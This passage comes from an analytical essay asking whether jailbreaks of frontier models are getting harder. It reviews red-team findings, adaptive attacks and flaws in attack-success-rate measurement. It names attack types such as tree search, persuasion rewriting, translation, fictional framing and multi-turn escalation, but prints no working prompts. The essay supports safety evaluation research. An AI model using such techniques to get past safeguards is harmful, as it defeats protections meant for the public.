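| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Not given | Not given | Safeguards judged very strong; no universal jailbreak known by June 30 | Anthropic |

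The Fable 5 result is the main exception to the pattern, but it is hard to weigh because Anthropic doesn't say how many hours CAISI worked. Less formal testers had also claimed successes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and Anthropic denied it was a real one.

GPT-5.6 is the better example for the view that attackers keep pace, because two groups tested it in different ways. Timm and colleagues ran static attacks and found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks, had found one in every round. Nasr and colleagues would predict this contrast, and here it appears in a leading commercial product.

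The comparison isn't controlled, though. AISI attacked the system while OpenAI was still changing it, and Timm and colleagues attacked it after OpenAI had applied the fixes. AISI also had grey-box access, which gave it inside information and signals that ordinary users lack. Some of the difference between the results could come from the fixes or the access rather than the attackers' ability to adapt.

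OpenAI has since reported a large improvement. Its *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that internal and external jailbreak testing also supports its claim of greater robustness. A pessimist would answer that the percentages come from OpenAI's own tests, and that many of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had looked even better in their developers' tests. Measuring how long outside experts need to jailbreak Astra under known conditions would answer that objection.

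### Six hours and seven hours

These tests may not be comparable with AISI's earlier ones, in which the time rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours. If they were, adding the six hours for GPT-5.5 would suggest a sharp rise followed by a halt, which would support the view that attackers have caught up.

The figures don't belong in one series, mainly because the subjects differ. The seven hours were for biology, the more heavily defended subject, and the six hours were for cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biology took his team five hours when those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Someone who compared GPT-5.5's six hours with those 10 minutes could claim that jailbreaking had become 36 times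 harder. This comparison is no better than the other one, because "other harmful content" may not mean cybersecurity, but it shows how much the answer depends on the starting point.

The standard for a successful jailbreak has changed too. In the biology tests, AISI measured how often a model complied with forbidden requests. The 2026 jailbreaks also had to keep working while the model carried out a long task, which gave safeguards many more chances to block them. Six hours in 2026 is therefore a more impressive result for attackers than six hours to get a set of answers.

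Reported jailbreak times may also be measured from different starting points. Testers who attack a system, report what they found and return to a repaired version already know a good deal about it. In its account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI doesn't say how much earlier work went into a jailbreak that took "hours", and "often within hours" is too imprecise to plot.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 make a better comparison because OpenAI built both and AISI attacked both on cybersecurity. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal signals, and it says the new safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity. AISI still got past them in hours. This would be good evidence that attackers had kept up with a substantial improvement if the red team had the same access both times, but the published accounts describe inside access only for GPT-5.6. The safeguards may have improved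 while the testers' job became easier.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI concedes much of the pessimists' case. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says its goal is to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It also gives reasons why AISI's successes don't mean an ordinary criminal could do the same damage.

Serious harm takes many successful steps, which is a reason Anthropic's researchers give for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI estimates that a serious cyberattack with the model's help needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one, the attack soon becomes impractical. In biology, OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to keep returning for help with laboratory problems, and would meet refusals or a ban along the way.

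A small calculation shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Suppose an attack needs 200 exchanges, a jailbreak gets through each one with a probability of 99%, and a single block ends the attempt. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

So a safeguard that stops only one exchange in a hundred would defeat most attempts. But if the jailbreak gets through 99.9% of exchanges, the whole attack succeeds about 82% of the time. The chain of steps therefore gives good protection only against an unreliable jailbreak, and it gives less if the attacker can rephrase a blocked request and carry on.

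AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 seem to have been reliable. They were universal, some worked through long tasks, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. When a jailbreak is this reliable, the argument from many steps has to rest on the other barriers OpenAI describes, such as account bans and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Those barriers may well stop many attackers, but AISI's results, as OpenAI reports them, don't show how many.

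OpenAI's second reason is that testers had help. AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Four private red-team organisations had similar access and tested for more than a month, starting on June 3. OpenAI says that before the launch it fixed everything they found. An attacker without this access gets much less feedback and would probably need longer than AISI did.

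Nobody has published how much longer. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should know the details of a defence, because a system that is safe only while its design stays secret may not be safe for long. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that, after months of development, an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest classifiers even without any inside information, though on accounts exempt from bans.

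The third part of the reply is the amount of work OpenAI put into finding jailbreaks first. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. Running 1,000 of those chips nonstop would take about a month to match that.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps each. With the blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This is bad for defenders because the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance, whereas the disguises that Anthropic's researchers studied made their model much less accurate. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none.

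The 10% result is more informative than the 0% result because it shows that the safeguards stopped most of what a strong jailbreak could otherwise have achieved, even before OpenAI had prepared for it. The 0% result shows that OpenAI can block an attack it has already studied, which pessimists accept. They would point out that even after such a large automated search, a few experts at AISI could still find universal jailbreaks within hours.

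OpenAI's search for jailbreaks is still useful. It probably finds and blocks the easiest ones first, so the rest should take more skill to find. But if there are very many possible jailbreaks, removing even a large number will hardly slow an expert who can invent new ones.

### What "every system was broken" proves

AISI's red team succeeded against every system it tested, which shows that none of them could keep out skilled and well-resourced attackers. The attacks may still have taken more effort over time, since the team would have reported a success whether it needed seven hours or seven weeks.

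In the post that announced its automated attack, UK AISI also wrote that certain safeguards now took more time, effort and expertise to break. Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, and he attributes the gains in safety to investment in engineering. On that account, the gains are real but will last only while developers keep investing in engineering.

0DIN, a company that pays people who report flaws, tested jailbreaks from its own catalogue on three successive Anthropic models. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. All three models could be jailbroken, but someone with a list of known attacks would have had far less success with Fable 5. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The catalogue also holds only known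 attacks, so the count doesn't measure how the models compare against an attacker who adapts.

Showing that attackers keep pace also takes more than a list of failures. It requires evidence that the effort needed to break the best systems stays roughly constant as defences improve. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure effort, and McKenzie and colleagues attacked a single research system. AISI's two tests of OpenAI's models come closest, but the question of access makes them hard to interpret. The adaptive studies do establish that a near-zero attack success rate on old attacks is not evidence that a defence will last. This undercuts many optimistic claims but doesn't prove that attackers keep pace.

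The published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* didn't change while Nasr and colleagues attacked them. Anthropic and OpenAI can change their deployed safeguards after an attack, so the attacker doesn't always move last. OpenAI had that chance during the rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, and AISI still succeeded each time. But the rounds took place within a short period before the launch, and a developer may need longer than that to fix a general weakness rather than a single jailbreak.

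### Findings that would refute each view

Repeating the same test on each new generation of the best-defended systems could show whether attackers are keeping pace. Several expert teams would attack each generation on the same subject, with the same access and the same definition of success, and record how long they took. If the times stayed flat or fell over several generations while developers kept adding safeguards, jailbreaking would not be getting harder, at least for experts. If the times kept rising even though the teams could invent new attacks, attackers would not be keeping pace.

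To test whether gains are temporary, a developer could keep one system unchanged and have a new team attack it a year later with the methods of that time. If the time needed to jailbreak it fell from seven hours to 20 minutes, the original gain would have been temporary. If the time stayed about the same, the defence would have lasted, and steady progress by attackers would look much less certain.

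A failed search could also count against the pessimists, provided it was long enough. Suppose a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs m hours on average. The probability that it finds nothing in T hours is then

e^(−T/m)

The chance of finding nothing falls to about 5% when T is three times m. Three hundred hours without a jailbreak would therefore be good evidence that this kind of team needs more than 100 hours on average. It couldn't show that the system is unbreakable, because a team that needed 1,000 hours on average would also find nothing in 300 hours about 74% of the time.

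Participants spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's latest classifier design without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. By the same rule, this suggests that finding one takes more than about 580 hours on average. The estimate holds only for the sort of people who took part, because outside experts broke a closely related design that had also withstood the prize programme.

If such repeated tests existed and independent teams reached similar results, people who think the published numbers can't show any trend would have to change their minds. AISI's comparison of two systems and its work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are a start, but they leave out or change too many of the conditions that must stay fixed.

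## The case that published success rates cannot show a trend

Until someone runs such repeated tests, most of the available numbers are attack success rates (ASRs) from separate studies. Measurement critics think these rates can't show whether jailbreaking has become harder, though they don't claim it is as easy as it ever was. If a 2023 paper reports an ASR of 60% and a 2026 paper reports 20%, the models may have improved, but differences between the two teams' methods could also explain the gap.

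### What two success rates must have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue this by analogy with medical trials. If two-year survival on a new drug is higher than three-year survival on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. More patients are alive after two years than after three whichever drug they take, and a larger trial wouldn't fix the comparison.

In their account, an ASR also estimates the underlying probability that an attack on a harmful request succeeds. That probability has no definite value until the researchers specify the population of requests, the attacker's conditions (including attempts, access and settings), and exactly which answers count as success. Two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each study measured its own accurately.

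Studies often break the first of these conditions by allowing different numbers of attempts. A 2023 paper on an attack called Generation Exploitation reported an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. But the new attack got 392 answers to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older attack got only one. Even with a 1% chance of success per answer, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least one success.

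The inventors credited their attack's success to the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. Only the ASR for the best of 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. They also sent harmful requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got an ASR of 83%. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model, the best reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. The two judges weren't identical, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

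The ranking of two attacks can also depend on the number of attempts, as it did in Feng and colleagues' tests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger reversal, from tests of eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while one that wraps the request in a fictional scene had 32% with a single answer. When both were allowed up to five answers, the fictional attack's ASR rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

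### The same attack under different instructions

The conditions also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested its effect on seven older open-weight models. They prepared three attacks against each model in its default state, then sent the same attack prompts again under five system prompts that each gave the model a different personality, such as extraverted or conscientious. None of these system prompts was related to safety, and harmful requests without a jailbreak failed under all of them.

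The effect on jailbreaks was sometimes very large. With a conscientious personality, the ASR of one attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% in the default state to 58%. That is 28 more successes out of 50 requests, which is far too many to be chance. The ASR of an attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher ASR than the default, but the highest of five results will often exceed a single result by chance.

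Two successive releases in this study show what the problem does to a trend. The figures are ASRs for one attack.

| System prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 90% |
| Conscientious | 76% | 86% |
| Agreeable | 72% | 52% |
| Extraverted | 80% | 38% |

A researcher who tested only the default state would conclude that nothing had changed between the releases. The newer model looks more than twice as resistant with the extraverted personality and somewhat less resistant with the conscientious one.

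Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as a translator or a maths teacher, because few people give a chatbot a personality from a psychology questionnaire. On Llama 2 13B, these prompts changed the ASR by between −10 and +50 percentage points from its default of 14%. The study didn't cover current flagship models, which may be less sensitive to role prompts. But developers revise their products' system prompts, so two tests of the same product may have used different instructions.

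### Harmless requests and useless answers

Success rates from two studies can also differ because one study's requests are less harmful than the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly forbidden requests behind the comparison of 17 jailbreaks and found that many were harmless. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten political requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy, they judged that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. This helps explain why 31% to 52% of the requests, depending on the model, "succeeded" without any jailbreak. A later study with properly harmful requests would report a lower ASR on the same models.

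Early studies also often counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading this was in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They repeated an attack that only translated requests into a little-used language, and that had a claimed ASR of 43% against GPT-4. The model complied, but its answers were mostly too empty or incoherent to be useful to an attacker.

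Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model score each answer for how specific and how convincing it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal and an empty answer both score zero. Souly and colleagues compared this score and several older methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT's were 0.01 too high. The phrase search also tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones.

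Language-model judges have since become the usual method, according to *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes another such judge. Published success rates could therefore have fallen since 2023 because researchers stopped counting empty answers as successes, even if the models hadn't become harder to jailbreak.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how large that effect can be by applying three judging methods to their eight attacks. The methods were a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a recent language model following StrongREJECT's instructions.

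| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scene | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain request, 100 tries (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the worst by the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed just translated the request back into English. All three methods gave plain requests an ASR of 0% on a single try, but when the requests were repeated 100 times, a person who informally checked the answers thought about 42% of the requests had really succeeded.

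Nobody has validated the third judge on these answers, so its figures may not be accurate. Small models produce more incoherent text, which judges probably disagree about most, so the gaps might be narrower for flagship models.

Modern judges also disagree with each other. Huang and colleagues ran eight existing judging methods on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after removing the obvious refusals. People had labelled about 22% of these answers as successes. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that one method would have reported an ASR of 92% for the same answers and another 0%. The method that found no successes still classified about 78% of the answers correctly, because most were failures, so a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its ASR is reliable.

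Human labels don't settle the matter either, because people also use different definitions of a successful jailbreak. Huang and colleagues required a complete, clear answer to the original question. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, another audit of judges, counted partial answers with heavy caveats as successes, and also counted wrong information if the model had tried to comply.

### How judge errors distort a trend

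Even when everyone agrees on the definition, a judge makes mistakes, and these mistakes can hide progress. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. Then

measured ASR = 0.90 × true ASR + 0.05 × (1 − true ASR)

If the true ASR is 8% on an older model, the reported ASR is 11.8%, made up of 7.2% real successes and 4.6% false alarms by the judge. If the true ASR is 2% on a newer model, the reported ASR is 6.7%, made up of 1.8% real successes and 4.9% false alarms. The true rate has fallen fourfold, but the reported rate has fallen less than twofold. Nearly three quarters of the successes reported for the newer model are false alarms, and a model that nobody could jailbreak would still score 5%. As models become more resistant, false alarms make up a larger share of the published rate.

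A change of judge can also create a trend where none exists. If the true ASR stays at 8% but the later study uses a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured ASR drops from 11.8% to 8.1%.

False alarms add up when a study allows many attempts per request and requires only one to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce an ASR of 39.5% after 50 attempts, even if every attempt failed. An attack that generates more answers can therefore appear stronger just because the judge has more chances to be wrong.

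This seems to happen in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared existing judges' verdicts with more than 6,000 human labels, for five attacks on four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, fell to last place.

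The title exaggerates how bad the judges are in general. An automatic judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, so the sample lacked easy cases such as flat refusals. But an ASR counts only flagged answers, so mistakes among them inflate it. The paper also gives contradictory figures for how many answers people labelled harmful, so the direction of its correction is more trustworthy than the size.

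### Leaked questions and unpublished failures

Even with a perfect judge, success rates could not show a trend if the model had been trained on the test requests. Researchers reuse a few public sets of requests. Nguyen et al. and Park et al., for example, both drew 50 requests from AdvBench, which was published in 2023. A developer could deliberately train a model to refuse these requests, or could include them in its training data by accident, along with other text from the web.

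Suppose a new model has an attack success rate of 40% on requests it has never seen, but has learned to refuse three quarters of the test questions every time. Its measured rate on the test would be 10%. Models released before the test can't have trained on it, so leaked test questions mostly lower the measured rates of newer models and create false evidence that jailbreaking is getting harder.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe such a leak only as a hypothetical, so it is a reason for doubt but not a documented fault in any particular ASR. Researchers could check for it by writing new requests of the same kind and difficulty and keeping them private. A real improvement would lower the ASR on both the old requests and the new ones.

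Selective publication can hide a real improvement, because researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. Suppose they invent 20 attacks a year and publish only those with a success rate above 80%. If ten attacks pass that mark in 2023 and one does in 2026, every published rate is above 80% in both years, even though the share of new attacks that pass has fallen from 50% to 5%. Developers of defences have an incentive to publish the ones that reduce the success rate to almost zero, so the literature can report nearly unbeatable attacks and nearly perfect defences at the same time.

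There is better evidence that researchers exaggerate their successes than that they hide their failures. Souly and colleagues suspect that most jailbreak inventors substantially overstate how well their attacks work. Huang and colleagues re-ran 11 attacks with their own judge and found that some did much worse than their inventors had reported. Neither paper shows how many failed attacks went unpublished.

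### What a single study can fix

One reply to the critics is that a single team can test old and new models together, with the same requests, attempts, settings and judge. Such a study removes most of the differences that make separate papers incomparable, and it reports every attack on every model, including the attacks that fail on the newer ones. Several teams have done this, including Huang and colleagues, who found generally lower attack success rates for newer models.

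If the judge has the same error rates on both models, even a poor judge can't reverse their order, as long as it is more likely to flag a real success than a failure. In the earlier example, its errors would shrink the measured difference to (0.90 − 0.05) × 6 = 5.1 percentage points, compared with the true 6.

Chouldechova and colleagues answer that standardising the set-up isn't enough, because the same judge may make different errors on different models. In their example, two models each have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of the answers from each. On model A, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On model B, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives a measured ASR of 60%, so B looks much less safe than A even though their true rates are the same.

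They also cite a real case, from a paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. With a rule-based judge, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language-model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so which model appeared easier to jailbreak depended on the judge. The same paper reports that judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe styles of response as compliance. Judges could make similar errors with a new generation of models that declines requests in a new style, for example by giving a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal.

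Testing every model with the same system prompt doesn't show how they would compare under another, as the two Llama releases demonstrate. Leaked questions still favour the newer model, as do attacks taken from papers that reported success on older models. A more convincing study would use fresh requests and several system prompts, and would have people label a sample of each model's answers to estimate and correct for the judge's errors.

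A large enough fall in the true ASR can still show up despite these errors. Suppose the older model has model A's judge errors and the newer one has model B's. A true fall from 50% to 10% would then be measured as a fall from 46% to 36%, but a true fall from 50% to 40% would be measured as a rise from 46% to 54%. How large a measured fall must be to be convincing depends on the judge's error rates for each model, which jailbreaking studies rarely report, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out.

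## Whether newer models resist the same attacks better

The most direct test for a trend is to send the same attacks to older and newer models and have the same judge assess the answers. In tests of models released between 2023 and 2025, the newer ones generally resisted attacks better, but in a 2026 test of three successive Anthropic models, the newest did worst.

### Models from 2023 to 2025

For their survey of attacks and defences, Xu and colleagues ran 13 published attacks on ten models with the 200 requests in HarmBench, and capped attacks that involve a conversation at 20 turns. GPT-4o and a trained classifier judged the answers, and human experts decided when the two disagreed. To check whether newer models had just learned the test questions, the researchers also attacked nine of the models with new requests that barely overlap with HarmBench. The table gives averages over the 13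 attacks.

| Model | Year | ASR on HarmBench | ASR on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 56.6% | 51.8% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 2025 | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | Not tested |
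| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 61.0% |

On HarmBench, the average attack success rate was 61% for models from 2023, 44% for those from 2024 and 36% for those from 2025. But release year explains only part of the difference between models. Qwen3 235B, from 2025, was as easy to jailbreak as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the most resistant model, o1-mini, came out in 2024. (The paper's text also gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of about 17%, but its table gives 23.2%.) Alibaba's three Qwen models show no steady improvement. The survey is therefore evidence that some developers' newer models resist these attacks much better, but it isn't evidence that newer models in general do.

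The averages also hide large differences between attacks. One attack searches for an effective prompt using signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. It succeeded on 95% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 5% or fewer against o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max. These four are closed models whose developers may not give users those probabilities, which may partly explain the low rates. Other attacks became less effective by a much smaller margin. One that builds up over several turns still had an ASR of 53% on o1-mini, and one that presents the request as a different task reached 68.5% on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

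Small differences between models mean little, because the same attack on the same model sometimes has quite different success rates in two of the paper's tables. One automated attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested with HarmBench requests both times, has a success rate of 18.5% in one table and 37% in the other.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the new requests that leaked test questions can't be the only reason newer models did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results support this conclusion, since its average hardly changed and was still less than half that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the newer models' lead as a group shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 6. The four models that the researchers class as older averaged 55% on HarmBench and 48% on the new requests, while the five newer ones went from 40% to 43%.

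The strangest change was in Qwen 2.5 Max. The attack that uses word probabilities never succeeded against it on HarmBench, but succeeded on 74% of the new requests. The model may have learned to refuse HarmBench's questions, or the attack may have failed on HarmBench for some technical reason. The check is imperfect either way, because two of the four "older" models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, came out after HarmBench and could have trained on it too.

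In a second check, the researchers simulated a leak by training two older models on HarmBench. This reduced the ASR of the same attack on Qwen 2.5 7B from 96% to 72%, compared with 0% on o1-mini. The newer models generally still did better than the older ones trained on HarmBench. This is reasonable evidence that leaked questions don't explain all of the improvement, although training two small models on a test may not have the same effect as a leak into a much larger model's training data.

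Huang and colleagues used a small version of JailMeter, a judge they built, to compare four models from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series. They tested each model with 11 attacks on 60 requests, divided equally among six kinds of harm such as harassment, self-harm and violence. The attacks generally succeeded less often against newer models, most clearly within a single family. On answers that people had labelled, the judge caught 90% of the successful attacks, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the failed ones. But all of those answers came from GPT-4o mini, so the judge's accuracy on other models is unknown.

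The way the researchers prepared the attacks is a bigger obstacle to inferring a trend. They used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, both fairly old, to produce the attack prompts, and then sent the same prompts to every model. Attacks that normally revise their prompts after each refusal therefore couldn't adapt to the other models. When Xu and colleagues prepared prompts on one model and sent them to another, ten of their 13 attacks worked less well on the second model, and six of those worked less than half as well. The second models were small and not especially well defended, so much of the loss probably occurred because the prompts suited the first model better. Some of the decline that Huang and colleagues found could have the same cause.

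### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested much newer models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The targets were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model faced 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories under two kinds of attack, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. In a tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts, keeps the ones that come closest to succeeding and develops them further. In a persuasion attack, it rewrites the request once using human persuasion techniques, without feedback.

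Five models, each from a different company, then judged every attempt that an automatic scorer had flagged as a success. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts the model answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
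| ASR among answered attempts, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was about twice as resistant as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released less than three months later, was less resistant than either. With more than 15,000 attempts per model, differences this large can't be sampling error.

The models also differed in how often they answered at all. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to nearly half the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Franco therefore recalculated the rates for only the attempts that each model answered. The two rates are related by

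ASR = share of attempts answered × ASR among answered attempts

In the tree search, Fable 5 answered about 52% of attempts, and 9.74% of those answers were jailbreaks, which gives the overall rate of 5.02%. Opus 4.8 answered about 84%, and 10.13% of those answers were jailbreaks. The two models were therefore about equally easy to jailbreak when they answered, and Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage in the tree search came almost entirely from refusing more often. Counting only the answered attempts made little difference to the persuasion results. Fable 5.1 was still jailbroken nearly 14 times as often as Fable 5, which he takes to be a real loss of resistance.

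Counting only answered attempts helps to explain the result, but it isn't a fairer measure of safety, because an attacker who gets an empty reply has failed and because the answered attempts differ from model to model. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts would succeed and a filter blocks 45 of the 100. If it blocks at random, an average of 5.5 of the 55 answered prompts succeed, which is still 10%. If it blocks all ten that would succeed and 35 others, the rate is zero. Fable 5's figures look more like the first case. If it otherwise behaved like Opus 4.8, its refusals blocked many attacks, but those that would have worked were no more likely to be blocked than the rest.

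That would fit the wide safety margin Anthropic set when it launched Fable 5, and Fable 5.1's higher share of answers would fit the company's later efforts to narrow that margin. But Franco didn't model production safeguards such as output filters, so it isn't clear whether the empty replies came from the model or from classifiers around it.

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round, using the same attack methods but a newer attacking model. The tree search also had a different scorer to guide it. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised both attacks' success rates by similar amounts, whereas the rate for persuasion rose far more than the rate for tree search. That argument is weak because a persuasion attack has only one chance and depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can make up for poor prompts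 by trying more of them.

Franco also argues that a stronger attacker can't make a model safer, yet the tree search's ASR on child-safety requests nearly halved, from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. This suggests that the model itself changed, but doesn't show how much its resistance to persuasion fell. Franco accepts that he can defend only the direction of the difference, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, which nobody has done yet, would settle the matter.

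The ranking also depends partly on how many of the five judges must agree. If two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the highest jailbreak rate (9.91%), just ahead of Fable 5.1 (9.75%). If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate would be three times that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did best under every rule, so the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is the more secure of the two findings.

The overall rates are also a poor measure of how well the models resist attacks on the subjects that Anthropic guards most closely. The requests have no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, and many concern fraud, insults or bad advice. On cybersecurity, the combined ASR fell from 9.24% for Opus 4.8 to 0.28% for Fable 5 and then rose only to 1.17% for Fable 5.1. The newest model did worst on economic and other crime, at 13.52%. A developer could therefore make progress on the most dangerous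 requests while its average ASR over all harmful requests rises.

### Single prompts and conversations

A trend can also depend on whether the attacker sends one prompt or has a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five developers both ways. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, splitting it up or approaching it gradually. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

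Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Some models that resisted most single-turn attacks did much worse over several turns. The rate rose from 2.19% in single-turn attacks to 11.16% in multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. A drop in the single-turn rate from one of a developer's models to the next therefore wouldn't by itself show that the newer model is harder to jailbreak over several turns.

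By contrast, attacks on the three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversation than in a single turn, by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone should not lower the success rate. The two tests must therefore differ in some other way, probably in the kinds of content requested. In the single-turn test, models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which are milder than most of what people mean by a jailbreak. The gap between a model's two rates therefore reflects more than the effect of extra turns.

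Conley and Chang describe their study as a snapshot, and it can't show a trend by itself. When they switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, its multi-turn ASR fell by 44.83 percentage points. A researcher who tested one release with reasoning off and the next with it on could therefore mistake the change of setting for a large improvement between releases. They also tested the models without the filters and system prompts of finished products, so their results don't measure how much progress developers have made with classifiers.

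### Two editions of one benchmark

A benchmark that one organisation repeats every year or so could provide the missing series. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, has begun one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the first complete edition, which covers eight open-weight models and no closed ones.

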